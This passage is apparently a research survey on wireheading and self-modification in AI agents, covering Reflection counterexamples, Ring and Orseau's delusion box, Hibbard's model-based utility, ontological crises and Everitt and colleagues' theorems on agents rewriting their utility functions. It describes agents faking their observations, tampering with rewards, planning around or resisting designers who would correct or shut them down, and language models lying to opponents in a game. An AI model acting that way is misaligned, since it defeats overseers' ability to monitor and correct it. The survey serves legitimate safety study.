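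David Christensen's 1991 counterexample to Reflection is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident already that you can fly. This is absurd, because taking the drug is no evidence that you can.

Some of the other counterexamples in Briggs's survey don't involve a drug. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget it. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you will put the chance that you ate it tonight at 10%. You know now that this estimate will be far too low. Neither you nor your later self has reasoned badly, so this is close to the example the objector asked for.

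In a case described by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin and take you to Shangri-la through the mountains if it lands heads or by sea if it lands tails. If you go by sea, they replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. If you go through the mountains, nobody interferes with your memory, but once you arrive you will be only 50% confident that it is accurate. A robot that remembers being able to write "delivered(parcel)" for itself has similar reason to doubt every such entry, including the true ones. To get a full score from a false entry, a perceived-utility robot would also have to erase its knowledge of the trick.

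Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument. Suppose there is an even chance that you will take LSQ, and you are sure that you can't fly. A bookmaker asks you for a ticket that pays $1 if you take the drug and can fly, and you give it away because you think it is worthless. You also bet 49.5 cents at even odds that you will take the drug. If you do take it, the bookmaker sells you an identical ticket for 99 cents, which now seems a fair price. You then lose 99 cents on the tickets and win 49.5 on the side bet. If you don't take it, you lose the side bet. You lose 49.5 cents either way, even though each bet looked fair to you when you made it.

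I doubt anyone would conclude from this that they should believe in flight before taking the drug.

Briggs holds that the sure loss exposes self-doubt, the suspicion that your own beliefs are or will be faulty, and that self-doubt is not incoherence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) instead rejects the argument because it relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, a person who violates Reflection but updates properly on evidence faces no sure loss. Critics of Reflection mostly offered cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would derange him. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them, generalised the principle and gave a new argument that did not rely on bets.

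Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who are certain that they will update properly on true evidence. Everyone else has to subtract a correction:

Cr<sub>0</sub>(*A* | Cr<sub>1</sub>(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*<sub>*r*</sub>

Here *D*<sub>*r*</sub> is the amount by which you expect *r* to exceed the confidence that your evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, but Persi is so eloquent that you will be completely convinced whether or not Persi knows. If Persi says heads, there is a 90% chance that Persi knows and a 5% chance that Persi guessed correctly. Your evidence then supports 95% confidence, but you will have 100%, so the correction *D*<sub>*r*</sub> is 0.05. In the simplest version of the LSQ case, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves your present confidence unchanged.

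The correction also measures the gap between the two decision rules. Take an agent whose utility is 1 if *A* is true and 0 otherwise, and which leaves its utility function alone. Averaging Briggs's equation over the levels of confidence that might follow an action *a* gives

PU(*a*) = TU(*a*) + E(*D* | *a*)

For the parcel robot, E(*D*) is 0 if it carries the parcel and 1 if it writes the entry. The perceived-utility rule amounts to ordinary expected utility plus a bonus for expected overconfidence.

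### Four abilities

The parcel robot's choice draws on four abilities:

- representing outcomes apart from observations, so that a parcel on a doorstep is a different thing from a record or picture of one
- attributing possibly false beliefs to its future self
- applying its present utility function to the outcomes it predicts
- predicting how it will act after an action has altered its beliefs or goals

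A true-utility agent must always represent outcomes and apply its present utility function to them, and for a single decision this may be enough. The robot doesn't need to consider what it will believe afterwards to work out that writing an entry leaves the parcel at the depot.

Most decisions, however, are followed by others. Suppose writing the entry takes no time, so the robot could write it first and then set off. If the robot assumes that it will go on acting on what it knows now, this plan scores 0.9, the same as setting off at once, and it has no reason not to write the entry. But once it finds "delivered(parcel)" in its memory, it will stay where it is. To foresee this, a true-utility robot has to predict what its altered self will believe, and from that how it will act.

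A perceived-utility planner has to predict what its later calculation will return. If that calculation depends on beliefs, the planner must be able to predict beliefs that differ from its present ones, but it does not have to classify them as false. It may not need to represent the parcel, as long as it can predict that a certain entry leads to a high number. Only the utility function its evaluator contains later counts, so the planner does not apply its present one to outcomes. Over several steps, it also has to predict its own behaviour, because a robot that passes the address and sees an empty doorstep will lose its score.

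An agent can therefore follow the perceived-utility rule without deceiving itself. To deceive itself, it needs a reason to think the belief is false, so its planner must also be able to represent the parcel as undelivered. Under either rule, an agent benefits from being able to attribute false beliefs to its future self, whether to avoid the deception or to arrange it.

A trial-and-error learner can manage without any of the four. A simple one stores an estimate of each action's reward and, after each attempt, moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Every evening a program checks the robot's memory and gives a reward of 1 if it finds "delivered(parcel)" and 0 otherwise. The estimate for carrying the parcel settles around 0.9. The estimate for writing the entry starts at 0, passes 0.9 on the 22nd attempt and keeps approaching 1, so the learner comes to prefer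 writing the entry.

To an observer, this learner seems to maximise perceived utility, but it has only two numbers and doesn't represent parcels or its later self. It wireheads without deceiving itself, much like Olds's rat at the lever. Unlike a planner, it can find the writing command only by accident, so a designer can protect it by keeping the command out of reach.

### Belief and fact in language models

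Researchers have tested whether language models can keep a person's beliefs separate from the facts, a simpler version of the parcel robot's task. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Belief in the Machine* that earlier researchers had focused on more complex questions and overlooked this one. Their benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

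The team published results for 24 models in November 2025. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), co-author James Zou gives an example. If you tell ChatGPT that you believe people use only 10% of their brains, then ask what fraction you believe they use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of acknowledging that you believe it.

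When the belief belonged to a third person ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false. They could evidently represent a false belief, so their errors about the user's false beliefs had some cause other than the objector's kind of memory, which has one entry for both the claim and the belief.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, traced much of the problem to models checking whether a statement is true instead of answering the question they were asked. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, 500 true and 500 false statements, each with 18 expressions of belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points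 higher on false statements. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the statement was true in 43% of answers. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

When Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction not to check the facts, average accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37%. Most of the failure therefore comes from how the models interpret the question, though even with the better instruction they got about a fifth of the false statements wrong. The experiment did not include the leading proprietary models.

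Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the distinction inside the models. A model is given a text in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, and completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup itself. They copied small parts of the model's internal activity from one example to another and checked whether the answer changed. One part holds the colour, and changing it affects answers about belief and reality almost equally. Another part, active at the point of the question, selects whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. So the stored colour has no label marking it as true or merely believed, much as the objector described, but the model can still distinguish the two when it retrieves the colour. In a related test of what a character could have seen, three models with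 about 3 billion parameters failed and three with about 7 billion succeeded.

Models also tend not to treat someone's belief as proof of a fact. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on false claims in 19 kinds of wording. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most.

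A model can still pass such tests because it knows about them. *Assertion and Belief* reports how 12 models responded to Moore's paradox, using 200 statements. Like people, the models generally rated "*p*, but I don't believe that" as less sensible than an ordinary sentence and more sensible than a contradiction. They also accepted it more often when a character was reading *p* aloud from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. But when Zheng and colleagues asked the models separately what a speaker would say in a given state of mind, and what state of mind an utterance implied, the answers did not match. The models seemed to be applying a rule they remembered about the paradox, and some named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Similarly, according to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), earlier studies of false belief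 commonly found that models were somewhat sensitive to what a character believed, but that small changes to the story could disrupt this.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had 28 models act on beliefs instead of describing them, to make remembered examples less useful. In a text game, characters move objects between containers and go in and out of a room. One character must then name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model can give up half a point to ask another player for information or tell them something, or it can pass without losing points. A good player informs a teammate whose information is out of date, and asks for help when it has been out of the room and may have missed a change.

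Without written reasoning, the most recent models matched ten human players at tracking what others believed, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. With written reasoning, several recent models reached the human level on that task too. Ackerman notes that reasoning models often copy out parts of the scenario before they choose. This may let them treat themselves as another character in the story, much as JGWeissman suggested an agent should treat its future self.

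The game tests whether a model notices its present ignorance, not whether it can foresee a false belief that it is about to give itself. But the reasoning models sometimes gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who had the right answer. They could plan to create a false belief in another player, and an agent that chooses option A must similarly plan to create one in its later self.

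## An agent that can alter its own observations

The parcel robot raised its score by writing a false entry in its own memory. The greenhouse machine could instead tape a photograph over its camera and leave its memory unchanged. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau defined tricks like the photograph mathematically, as a "delusion box", and asked which kinds of agent would use it.

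### The box and four agents

At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. The box sits between the agent and the inner environment, which contains the seedlings. The inner environment produces an observation *o*<sub>e</sub>, the box runs a program *d* written by the agent on it, and the agent receives *o* = *d*(*o*<sub>e</sub>). Each action has one part for the box and another for the inner environment, so the agent can water the plants and change what it sees of them at the same time. At first, the box passes every observation on unchanged.

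Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents modelled on AIXI. They differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps. In the table, ρ(*h*) is the prior probability an agent assigns to its history *h*.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | the reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | a fixed number of future steps, equally | yes |
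| Goal seeker | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | all, each half as much as the one before | yes |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | a fixed number of future steps, equally | yes |
| Knowledge seeker | −ρ(*h*) | one distant step | not consistently |

The reward seeker has the simplest case. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever, but at first it only suspects that the box exists, with probability P(box). Let r̄ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P(box) × 1, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Honest work is worth at most P(box) × r̄ + (1 − P(box)) × 1, even if it earns a perfect reward when there is no box. The agent will therefore certainly use the box once

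P(box) > P(box) × r̄ + 1 − P(box)

which rearranges to

P(box) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An agent that already does well has less to gain from the box and needs to be surer that it exists, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work is perfect. The formula also favors honest work. If honest work earns r̄ whether or not the box exists, the agent switches as soon as P(box) exceeds r̄, so the thresholds in these examples fall to 0.5 and 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to raise P(box) above the threshold.

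The goal seeker has more reason to act quickly, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose it can fake the right observations in *n* steps or reach the goal honestly in *l* steps. If P(box) is the probability that the box exists, faking is worth at least P(box) × 2<sup>−*n*</sup> and reaching the goal honestly is worth at most 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The agent will therefore fake the observations if P(box) exceeds 2<sup>*n*−*l*</sup>. For example, if faking takes one step and reaching the goal honestly takes four, any probability above 1/8 is enough.

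The prediction-seeking agent does best when its observations are easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight, so the number of errors an agent makes before settling on a hypothesis is roughly −log<sub>2</sub> of that hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose environments with a box have a total prior probability of 1/16, and the actual environment, specified in full, has a prior probability of about one in a million. The agent then needs about 4 errors to become confident that there is a box, but about 20 to learn the full environment. After those 4 errors, it can have the box output a constant signal and never be wrong again.

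This would be very bad for the knowledge seeker. Its utility rises as it rules out environments, which lowers ρ(*h*), the total prior probability of the environments that could have produced its history. While the box feeds it the output of its own program, every environment that contains a box predicts the same observations, so the agent can't rule out any of them. To learn which one it is in, it has to observe the environment without the box.

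Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. That is hard to accept, since a knowledge seeker places no value on whether the seedlings live. It would rather watch coin tosses, because each toss rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses. Hibbard makes the related objection that the knowledge seeker's utility function is very specialised, while designers need a method that works for many goals.

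The word "delusion" is slightly misleading here, because none of the three agents ends up with a false belief. The reward seeker remembers programming the box, overwrites only the reward, and still receives the rest of each observation. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they see, so they lose information about the environment. All three follow the true-utility rule, with utility functions that score observations.

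### Agents that only try to survive

So far the agents have been immortal, so using the box carried no risk for them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a reward seeker whose program can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the box to report a reward of 0. An intact reward seeker sets the box to report 1, so its reward is 1 when its program is intact and 0 otherwise. This is the same as the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also weight future steps the same way, so the same actions are best for both.

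This argument covers a special case and assumes agents that already know their environment, though Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to eventually behave the same way. The same reasoning applies to the greenhouse. Once the photograph is up, the machine's reward can't rise any further, but it can fall if a grower removes the photograph or reprograms the machine. The machine therefore has reason to plan around the growers, as Olds's rat at the lever did not, and no reason to tend the seedlings.

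The other two agents that use the box have a harder time because they need to see danger coming, and the box stops them seeing anything outside it. The goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box. The prediction seeker makes errors every time it looks outside. The knowledge seeker also has to stay intact in order to learn, but it still has to find something surprising.

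### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard's 2012 answer is an agent that infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and computes utility from the model's hidden states.

The environment has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either on or off. At each step, *r* takes the value that *s* had one step earlier, and *v* takes the value that *r* had. The variable *s* turns on if exactly one of *r* and *v* was on, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. The agent observes *s* and *v* but not *r*. It also has a delusion box, which can replace the observed values of *s* and *v* with any values the agent chooses. The agent's goal is to set a variable *a* equal to "the environment variable that is not observed", a description its designer wrote before the agent knew anything about the variables.

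1. **The agent learns a model.** During a training period it explores under a separate utility function. The two visible lamps mostly repeat a sequence of seven patterns. Two lamps have only four combinations, so they can't keep track of a place in a seven-step sequence. When the agent turns the box on and off again, the sequence usually resumes at the right place, so something outside its observations must have kept count. The shortest model that fits has a third lamp and the rules above.
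2. **It finds its goal in the model.** Only *r* fits the description, so its utility is 1 when *a* equals *r* and 0 otherwise.
3. **It evaluates leaving the box off.** Lamp *r* now shows what *s* showed a step ago, which the agent saw. It can match *r* every time.
4. **It evaluates turning the box on.** It must now work out *r* from older observations. Its first guess is still certain to be right, but its second has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors build up if the box stays on. By these rules it is right 96% of the time on the sixth guess and 72% after about 70 steps, and in the end it might as well toss a coin.

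The agent leaves the box off. It could use the box to display any pattern it wanted, but it would know from its record of its own actions where the pattern came from, so the pattern would not improve its estimate of *r*. An agent that scored 1 whenever it *saw* lamp *s* lit would turn the box on, because it would then score 1 at every step instead of about 0.5 on average.

Hibbard explains the result generally by saying that these agents do better with sharper estimates of hidden variables, which require observation. The greenhouse machine has the same reason to keep its lens clear, since it can't respond to a frost it doesn't detect. This reason disappears in a fully predictable world. If lamp *s* never broke its rule, an agent that had learned the rules could turn on the box and still predict *r* perfectly, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by using the box. Hibbard acknowledges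 that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

### A function of the world that still rewards delusion

It would be easy to conclude that an agent is safe from the box if its utility depends on the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter found a counterexample. They split the state *s* into an inner state *š*, such as the plants and the weather, and a delusion function *d*, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the signal. They then define

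*u*(*s*) = *d*(*u*′(*s*))

where *u*′ is some sensible measure, such as the share of seedlings alive. This is a function of the state, as required, but the state includes the sensors. The function reaches its maximum in any state where *d* turns every input into 1. A photograph over a lens is as much a part of the world as a seedling is, and a utility function can score either.

To rule this out, Everitt and Hutter require that *u* depend on the inner state alone. The proof takes one line. Writing *B* for the agent's beliefs,

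Σ *B*(*š*, *d* | *a*) × *u*(*š*) = Σ *B*(*š* | *a*) × *u*(*š*)

The sum doesn't depend on the delusion, so the agent can't raise its expected utility by changing *d* alone. If changing *d* can alter utility by at most ε, the expected utility of every action is still within ε of what the inner state alone would give it, so an agent choosing between two actions would give up at most 2ε of real value for the sake of a delusion.

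The lamp agent passes this test because the box cannot change *r*. It would fail if its goal were to make *a* equal the first value it observes, instead of the hidden lamp. With the box off, it would have to predict lamp *s*, which it does correctly 99% of the time. With the box on, it would choose the value it observes and set *a* to match, so it would always be right. It would therefore turn the box on to gain one percentage point of accuracy, even though it computes its utility from an accurate learned model throughout.

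Hibbard's proposition still holds, since it concerned a different goal. But the protection depends on which variable the designer's description picks out, and the designer has to write that description before seeing the variables.

### Finding the goal in the model

Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can write the model and the utility function together. In the second situation, the designer knows nothing about the environment and can't write a model-based utility function. The physical world is between these two. The designer knows that it contains people, businesses and crops, and can describe them in text, pictures or sound, but the agent must find what matches those descriptions in the model it learns. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent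 must find both John Smith and his health in that model. If nothing matches, the agent fails, or keeps learning in case a later model contains a match.

Hibbard assumes that the agent comes with an algorithm for the matching. He does not specify how it works, but points to research on recognising people and objects. That research may not be enough, because a system that recognises seedlings in pictures would also recognise them in the photograph over the lens.

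In a later note, Hibbard plays down the dependence on a good model, because an agent with a bad one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true, but an accurate model can still contain both the seedlings and the camera image, and the agent can't tell from the model's accuracy which of them its designer meant.

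The match may also fail later, when the agent replaces its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything. An agent that values only its inputs never has this problem, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for that.

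Alternatively, the agent can translate its utility function *u* into the new model. *u* assigns numbers to the states of the old model, and a map φ converts each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The agent scores a new state by averaging *u* over that distribution. De Blanc looks for a φ and a second map in the other direction that meet two criteria. Converting a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model and converting back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

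In de Blanc's test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it thinks has four squares, but then it discovers that there are five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, produced a map between the old and new squares. The map matches the two ends almost perfectly and splits the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, the same map would give the fourth of the five a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and it is less clear that this is what anyone intended.

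De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It has a further problem for agents with a delusion box. Suppose the greenhouse machine's first model has only two states, "plants alive" and "plants dead", and a camera that always shows which is true. The machine then learns about photographs, and its new model includes a state in which the plants are dead and a photograph of healthy ones covers the lens. The method requires corresponding states to predict the same observations, which favours mapping this new state to "plants alive", the only old state in which the camera shows healthy plants. The translated utility function would then reward the photograph, even though the original was about plants.

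In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth finds the same difficulty between a person and an AI that is trying to help them. People's values depend on latent variables, which they infer rather than sense directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy, not just to seem happy, but the stranger's happiness, as they conceive of it, is a variable in their own model of the world. Such a variable may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone could want ghosts to really be happy, even though ghosts don't exist.

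Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in the AI's model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but the things the person values may not appear in the AI's own model. Some concepts should carry over because they pick out patterns that any good model would need. For example, even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you something about other trees. For the rest, a commenter on the post argued that an AI shouldn't rely on a general method of matching. People have long experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist, the commenter argued, and an AI should learn how they would want to handle such cases.

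The problem matters for the choice between the two decision rules because the true-utility rule needs an actual state of the world for *u* to score. Wentworth describes an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its news shows mass graves, but they don't notice graves that are missing from the pictures. The AI concludes that people prefer massacres to go unreported, so it has learned to maximise their perceived utility. Calling this a mistake assumes that people's values refer to the actual deaths, which seems a safe assumption. But if their values refer to ghosts, there may be no true utility for the perceived utility to differ from.

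### General utility functions for AIXI

Ordinary AIXI is a reward seeker, so it would use the box. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter allowed any continuous function of its whole history of actions and observations in place of its sum of rewards. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists for any such function, but without continuity there may be none. Suppose an agent doesn't discount the future and receives 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*. It should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

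They also had to decide how to treat a history that stops. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing observations, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Theorists have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and show what follows if the agent assumes the worst. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

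In one of their examples, the agent's choice depends on whether its designer interprets a gap in its predictions as death or as ignorance. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 at each step. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The first step has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. If stopping means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent takes action 1, as a survival agent would. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 per step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes action 2.

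The extension doesn't by itself remove the incentive to use the delusion box. The new class of utility functions includes the discounted sum of rewards, and an agent with that function is ordinary AIXI, which still has an incentive to use the box. The class also includes functions that give the agent no credit for a photograph. For example, a discounted sum of Hibbard's model-based utilities is continuous because each utility is between 0 and 1 and those far in the future carry little weight. Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss delusion, and their theory applies equally well to both kinds of function. The theory also assumes that the utility function is fixed, but a machine that can reach its own lens may also be able to reach the memory where the function is stored.

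## A chess player that can rewrite its own utility function

An agent that can edit its utility function doesn't need a delusion box, because it can change what counts as success. Two early accounts of self-improving machines predicted that such an agent would normally leave its goal unchanged.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, utility function and initial code, and searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that changing now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the comparison already covers any better rewrite the program might find later. The program may even replace its utility function,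 but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

Omohundro (2008) claimed more generally in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption. They would also want to make their goals explicit, according to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's presentation. For example, a chess player that also has to play checkers must decide how much each game matters, and it can record the answer in a utility function.

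*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the argument for goal preservation with an AI that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Because the AI hasn't switched yet, it judges both goals by the number of paperclips that would result, so it will probably keep its old goal.

Later work often builds on this conclusion without re-examining it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, adopts what it calls the standard assumption that agents are certain their utilities won't change. But the argument holds only if the agent scores its options by its present goal and knows that it will behave differently after the switch. Everitt and colleagues built a model in which either condition can fail.

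### Three ways to value a plan

The agent plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects it to look for good chess moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command replacing its utility function with "return 1". Every situation then has a utility of 1, including a lost game.

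Each action in the model has two parts, a chess move and a choice of the utility function to use from the next step on. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule that maps each history to an action. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy, because a program that improves over a hundred games may still be following one fixed rule for learning from them. The agent can choose any utility function or policy at any step. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but an agent that rejects harmful changes when every change is available should also reject them when fewer are.

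The discount factor γ is 0.9, so utility at each step has 90% of the weight of utility at the step before. In the table, *k* is the number of steps from now, *u*<sub>now</sub> is the agent's present utility function, and *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is the one it will have after the action at step *k*. E<sub>plan</sub> is the expected value if the agent sticks to its present plan, and E<sub>real</sub> is the expected value given how the agent will behave after its utility function changes.

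| Agent | Value of a plan | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Σ γ<sup>*k*</sup> × E<sub>plan</sub>(*u*<sub>*k*</sub>) | seeks it | comes to care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Σ γ<sup>*k*</sup> × E<sub>plan</sub>(*u*<sub>now</sub>) | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Σ γ<sup>*k*</sup> × E<sub>real</sub>(*u*<sub>now</sub>) | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

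Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it plays properly. Over an endless future, the discounted total is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it installs "return 1", it will have no reason to make good moves, or even legal ones, so its average reward will fall to 0.1 and its discounted total to 1.

The hedonistic agent compares 6 with 10, because its new function will score every step at 1, so it submits the command. The realistic agent compares 6 with 1 and keeps playing chess. The ignorant agent compares 6 with 6, because it scores the future by its present function and assumes it will keep making its planned moves.

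The hedonistic agent follows the perceived-utility rule without deceiving itself, and the other two follow the true-utility rule. The ignorant agent cannot predict how it will act after an action has altered its goals.

### What the theorems prove

The paper has a theorem for each agent. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent can do no better than install "return 1" at every step. No step can have a utility above 1, so no plan can be worth more than

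1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Rewriting its utility function gives the agent this maximum whatever chess moves it makes. The same is true of a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour, so foresight alone wouldn't keep it playing chess. After the change, the agent might care only about stopping anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to shut down, or it might not care whether it is shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each would happen.

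Theorem 15 compares two plans that an ignorant agent might make, which contain the same moves and differ only in what the agent installs at one step. The agent expects the same future under both and scores it with its present utility function, so the plans have equal value and the agent may pick either one. This indifference is dangerous because an agent can modify itself without a special command. A Mars rover, for example, can do so by driving into a rock and damaging its computer. An ignorant rover would consider the damage to its wheels but not the effect on its later decisions.

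Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will choose equally good actions, judged by the initial utility function. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering an action that installs a new policy.
2. Suppose that after at least one possible observation, the new policy would do worse than the original.
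3. The agent gives every observation some probability, so installing the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than making the same chess move and keeping the original.
4. An optimal agent therefore won't install it. Any policy it does install must be optimal at the next step, where the same reasoning applies again.

The agent may still make harmless changes. It could install a policy that finds the same moves faster, or one that would play badly only in positions that can't arise. Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never self-modifies, but this is also true for ignorant agents, so the result doesn't show that an agent is safe. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

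The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must know what each command will do to it, and nobody else can edit it. Its utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe next must not depend on which modifications it has made, so the rest of the world must respond only to its chess moves.

Everitt and colleagues also concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the initial utility of what really happens and define a realistic agent as one that maximises this. The comparison with the other two agents is more informative. It shows that to preserve its goals, an agent must both foresee the effects of modifying itself and judge outcomes by its present utility function, and that it can do either without the other.

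Because Theorem 16 covers only changes to the agent itself, a realistic chess agent might still hack the chess program to give it a reward of 1 for every move. A designer watching the games would see little difference. Realistic agents may also resist a designer who wants to correct a bad utility function, stop themselves from learning a better one, or remove a routine that makes them explore even when exploring lowers expected utility.

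### A goal that changes between two moves

So far the agent has chosen whether to change its goal. In a game from the comments on Heinisch's LessWrong post *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), an outside program changes it. The agent makes two moves, sending A or B each time. Between the moves, the program rewrites the payoffs in the agent's memory, and the agent can predict this.

| Moves | AA | AB | BA | BB |
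|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoff | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff after the first move | −1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

By the second move, the agent has the new payoffs. It now prefers AB to AA and BB to BA, so it sends B whichever move it made first.

The hedonistic agent scores the outcome by the payoffs it will have at the end. It plans AB, expects 10 and carries out the plan. The ignorant agent scores the outcome by the original payoffs and plans AA, also expecting 10. But once the payoffs change, it sends B, and the result is AB, the worst outcome under the original payoffs. Both agents make the same two moves, but only the ignorant one mispredicts its second move.

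The realistic agent knows that it will send B on the second move. It compares AB, worth −1, with BB, worth 1, and starts with B. It gets 1 instead of the 10 it could have had with a stable goal.

Suppose the agent could give up some utility to block the program. With the program blocked, the realistic agent could play AA and get 10, so it would give up as much as 9 to block it. The other two agents expect 10 whether or not the payoffs change, so they would give up nothing. Of the three, only the realistic agent has the drive that Omohundro described.

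### Heinisch's agents and the Simpleton Gambit

The game was a reply to three agents Heinisch had described in the post. In the imagined setup, a screen displays the agent's utility function, and the display can change at every step.

- Agent 1 pursues whatever goal is on the screen now and acts as if it always will. It corresponds to the ignorant agent.
- Agent 2 tries to maximise the utility it experiences at each step, according to the screen at that step. It corresponds to the hedonistic agent.
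- Agent 3 judges everything in hindsight, by the function that the screen will show at the end.

Heinisch tested them on the Simpleton Gambit, which Orseau and Ring devised in 2011. The agent can have maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that repeats one default action. In Heinisch's version, the screen will show a utility function that gives the simpleton's life the highest possible score.

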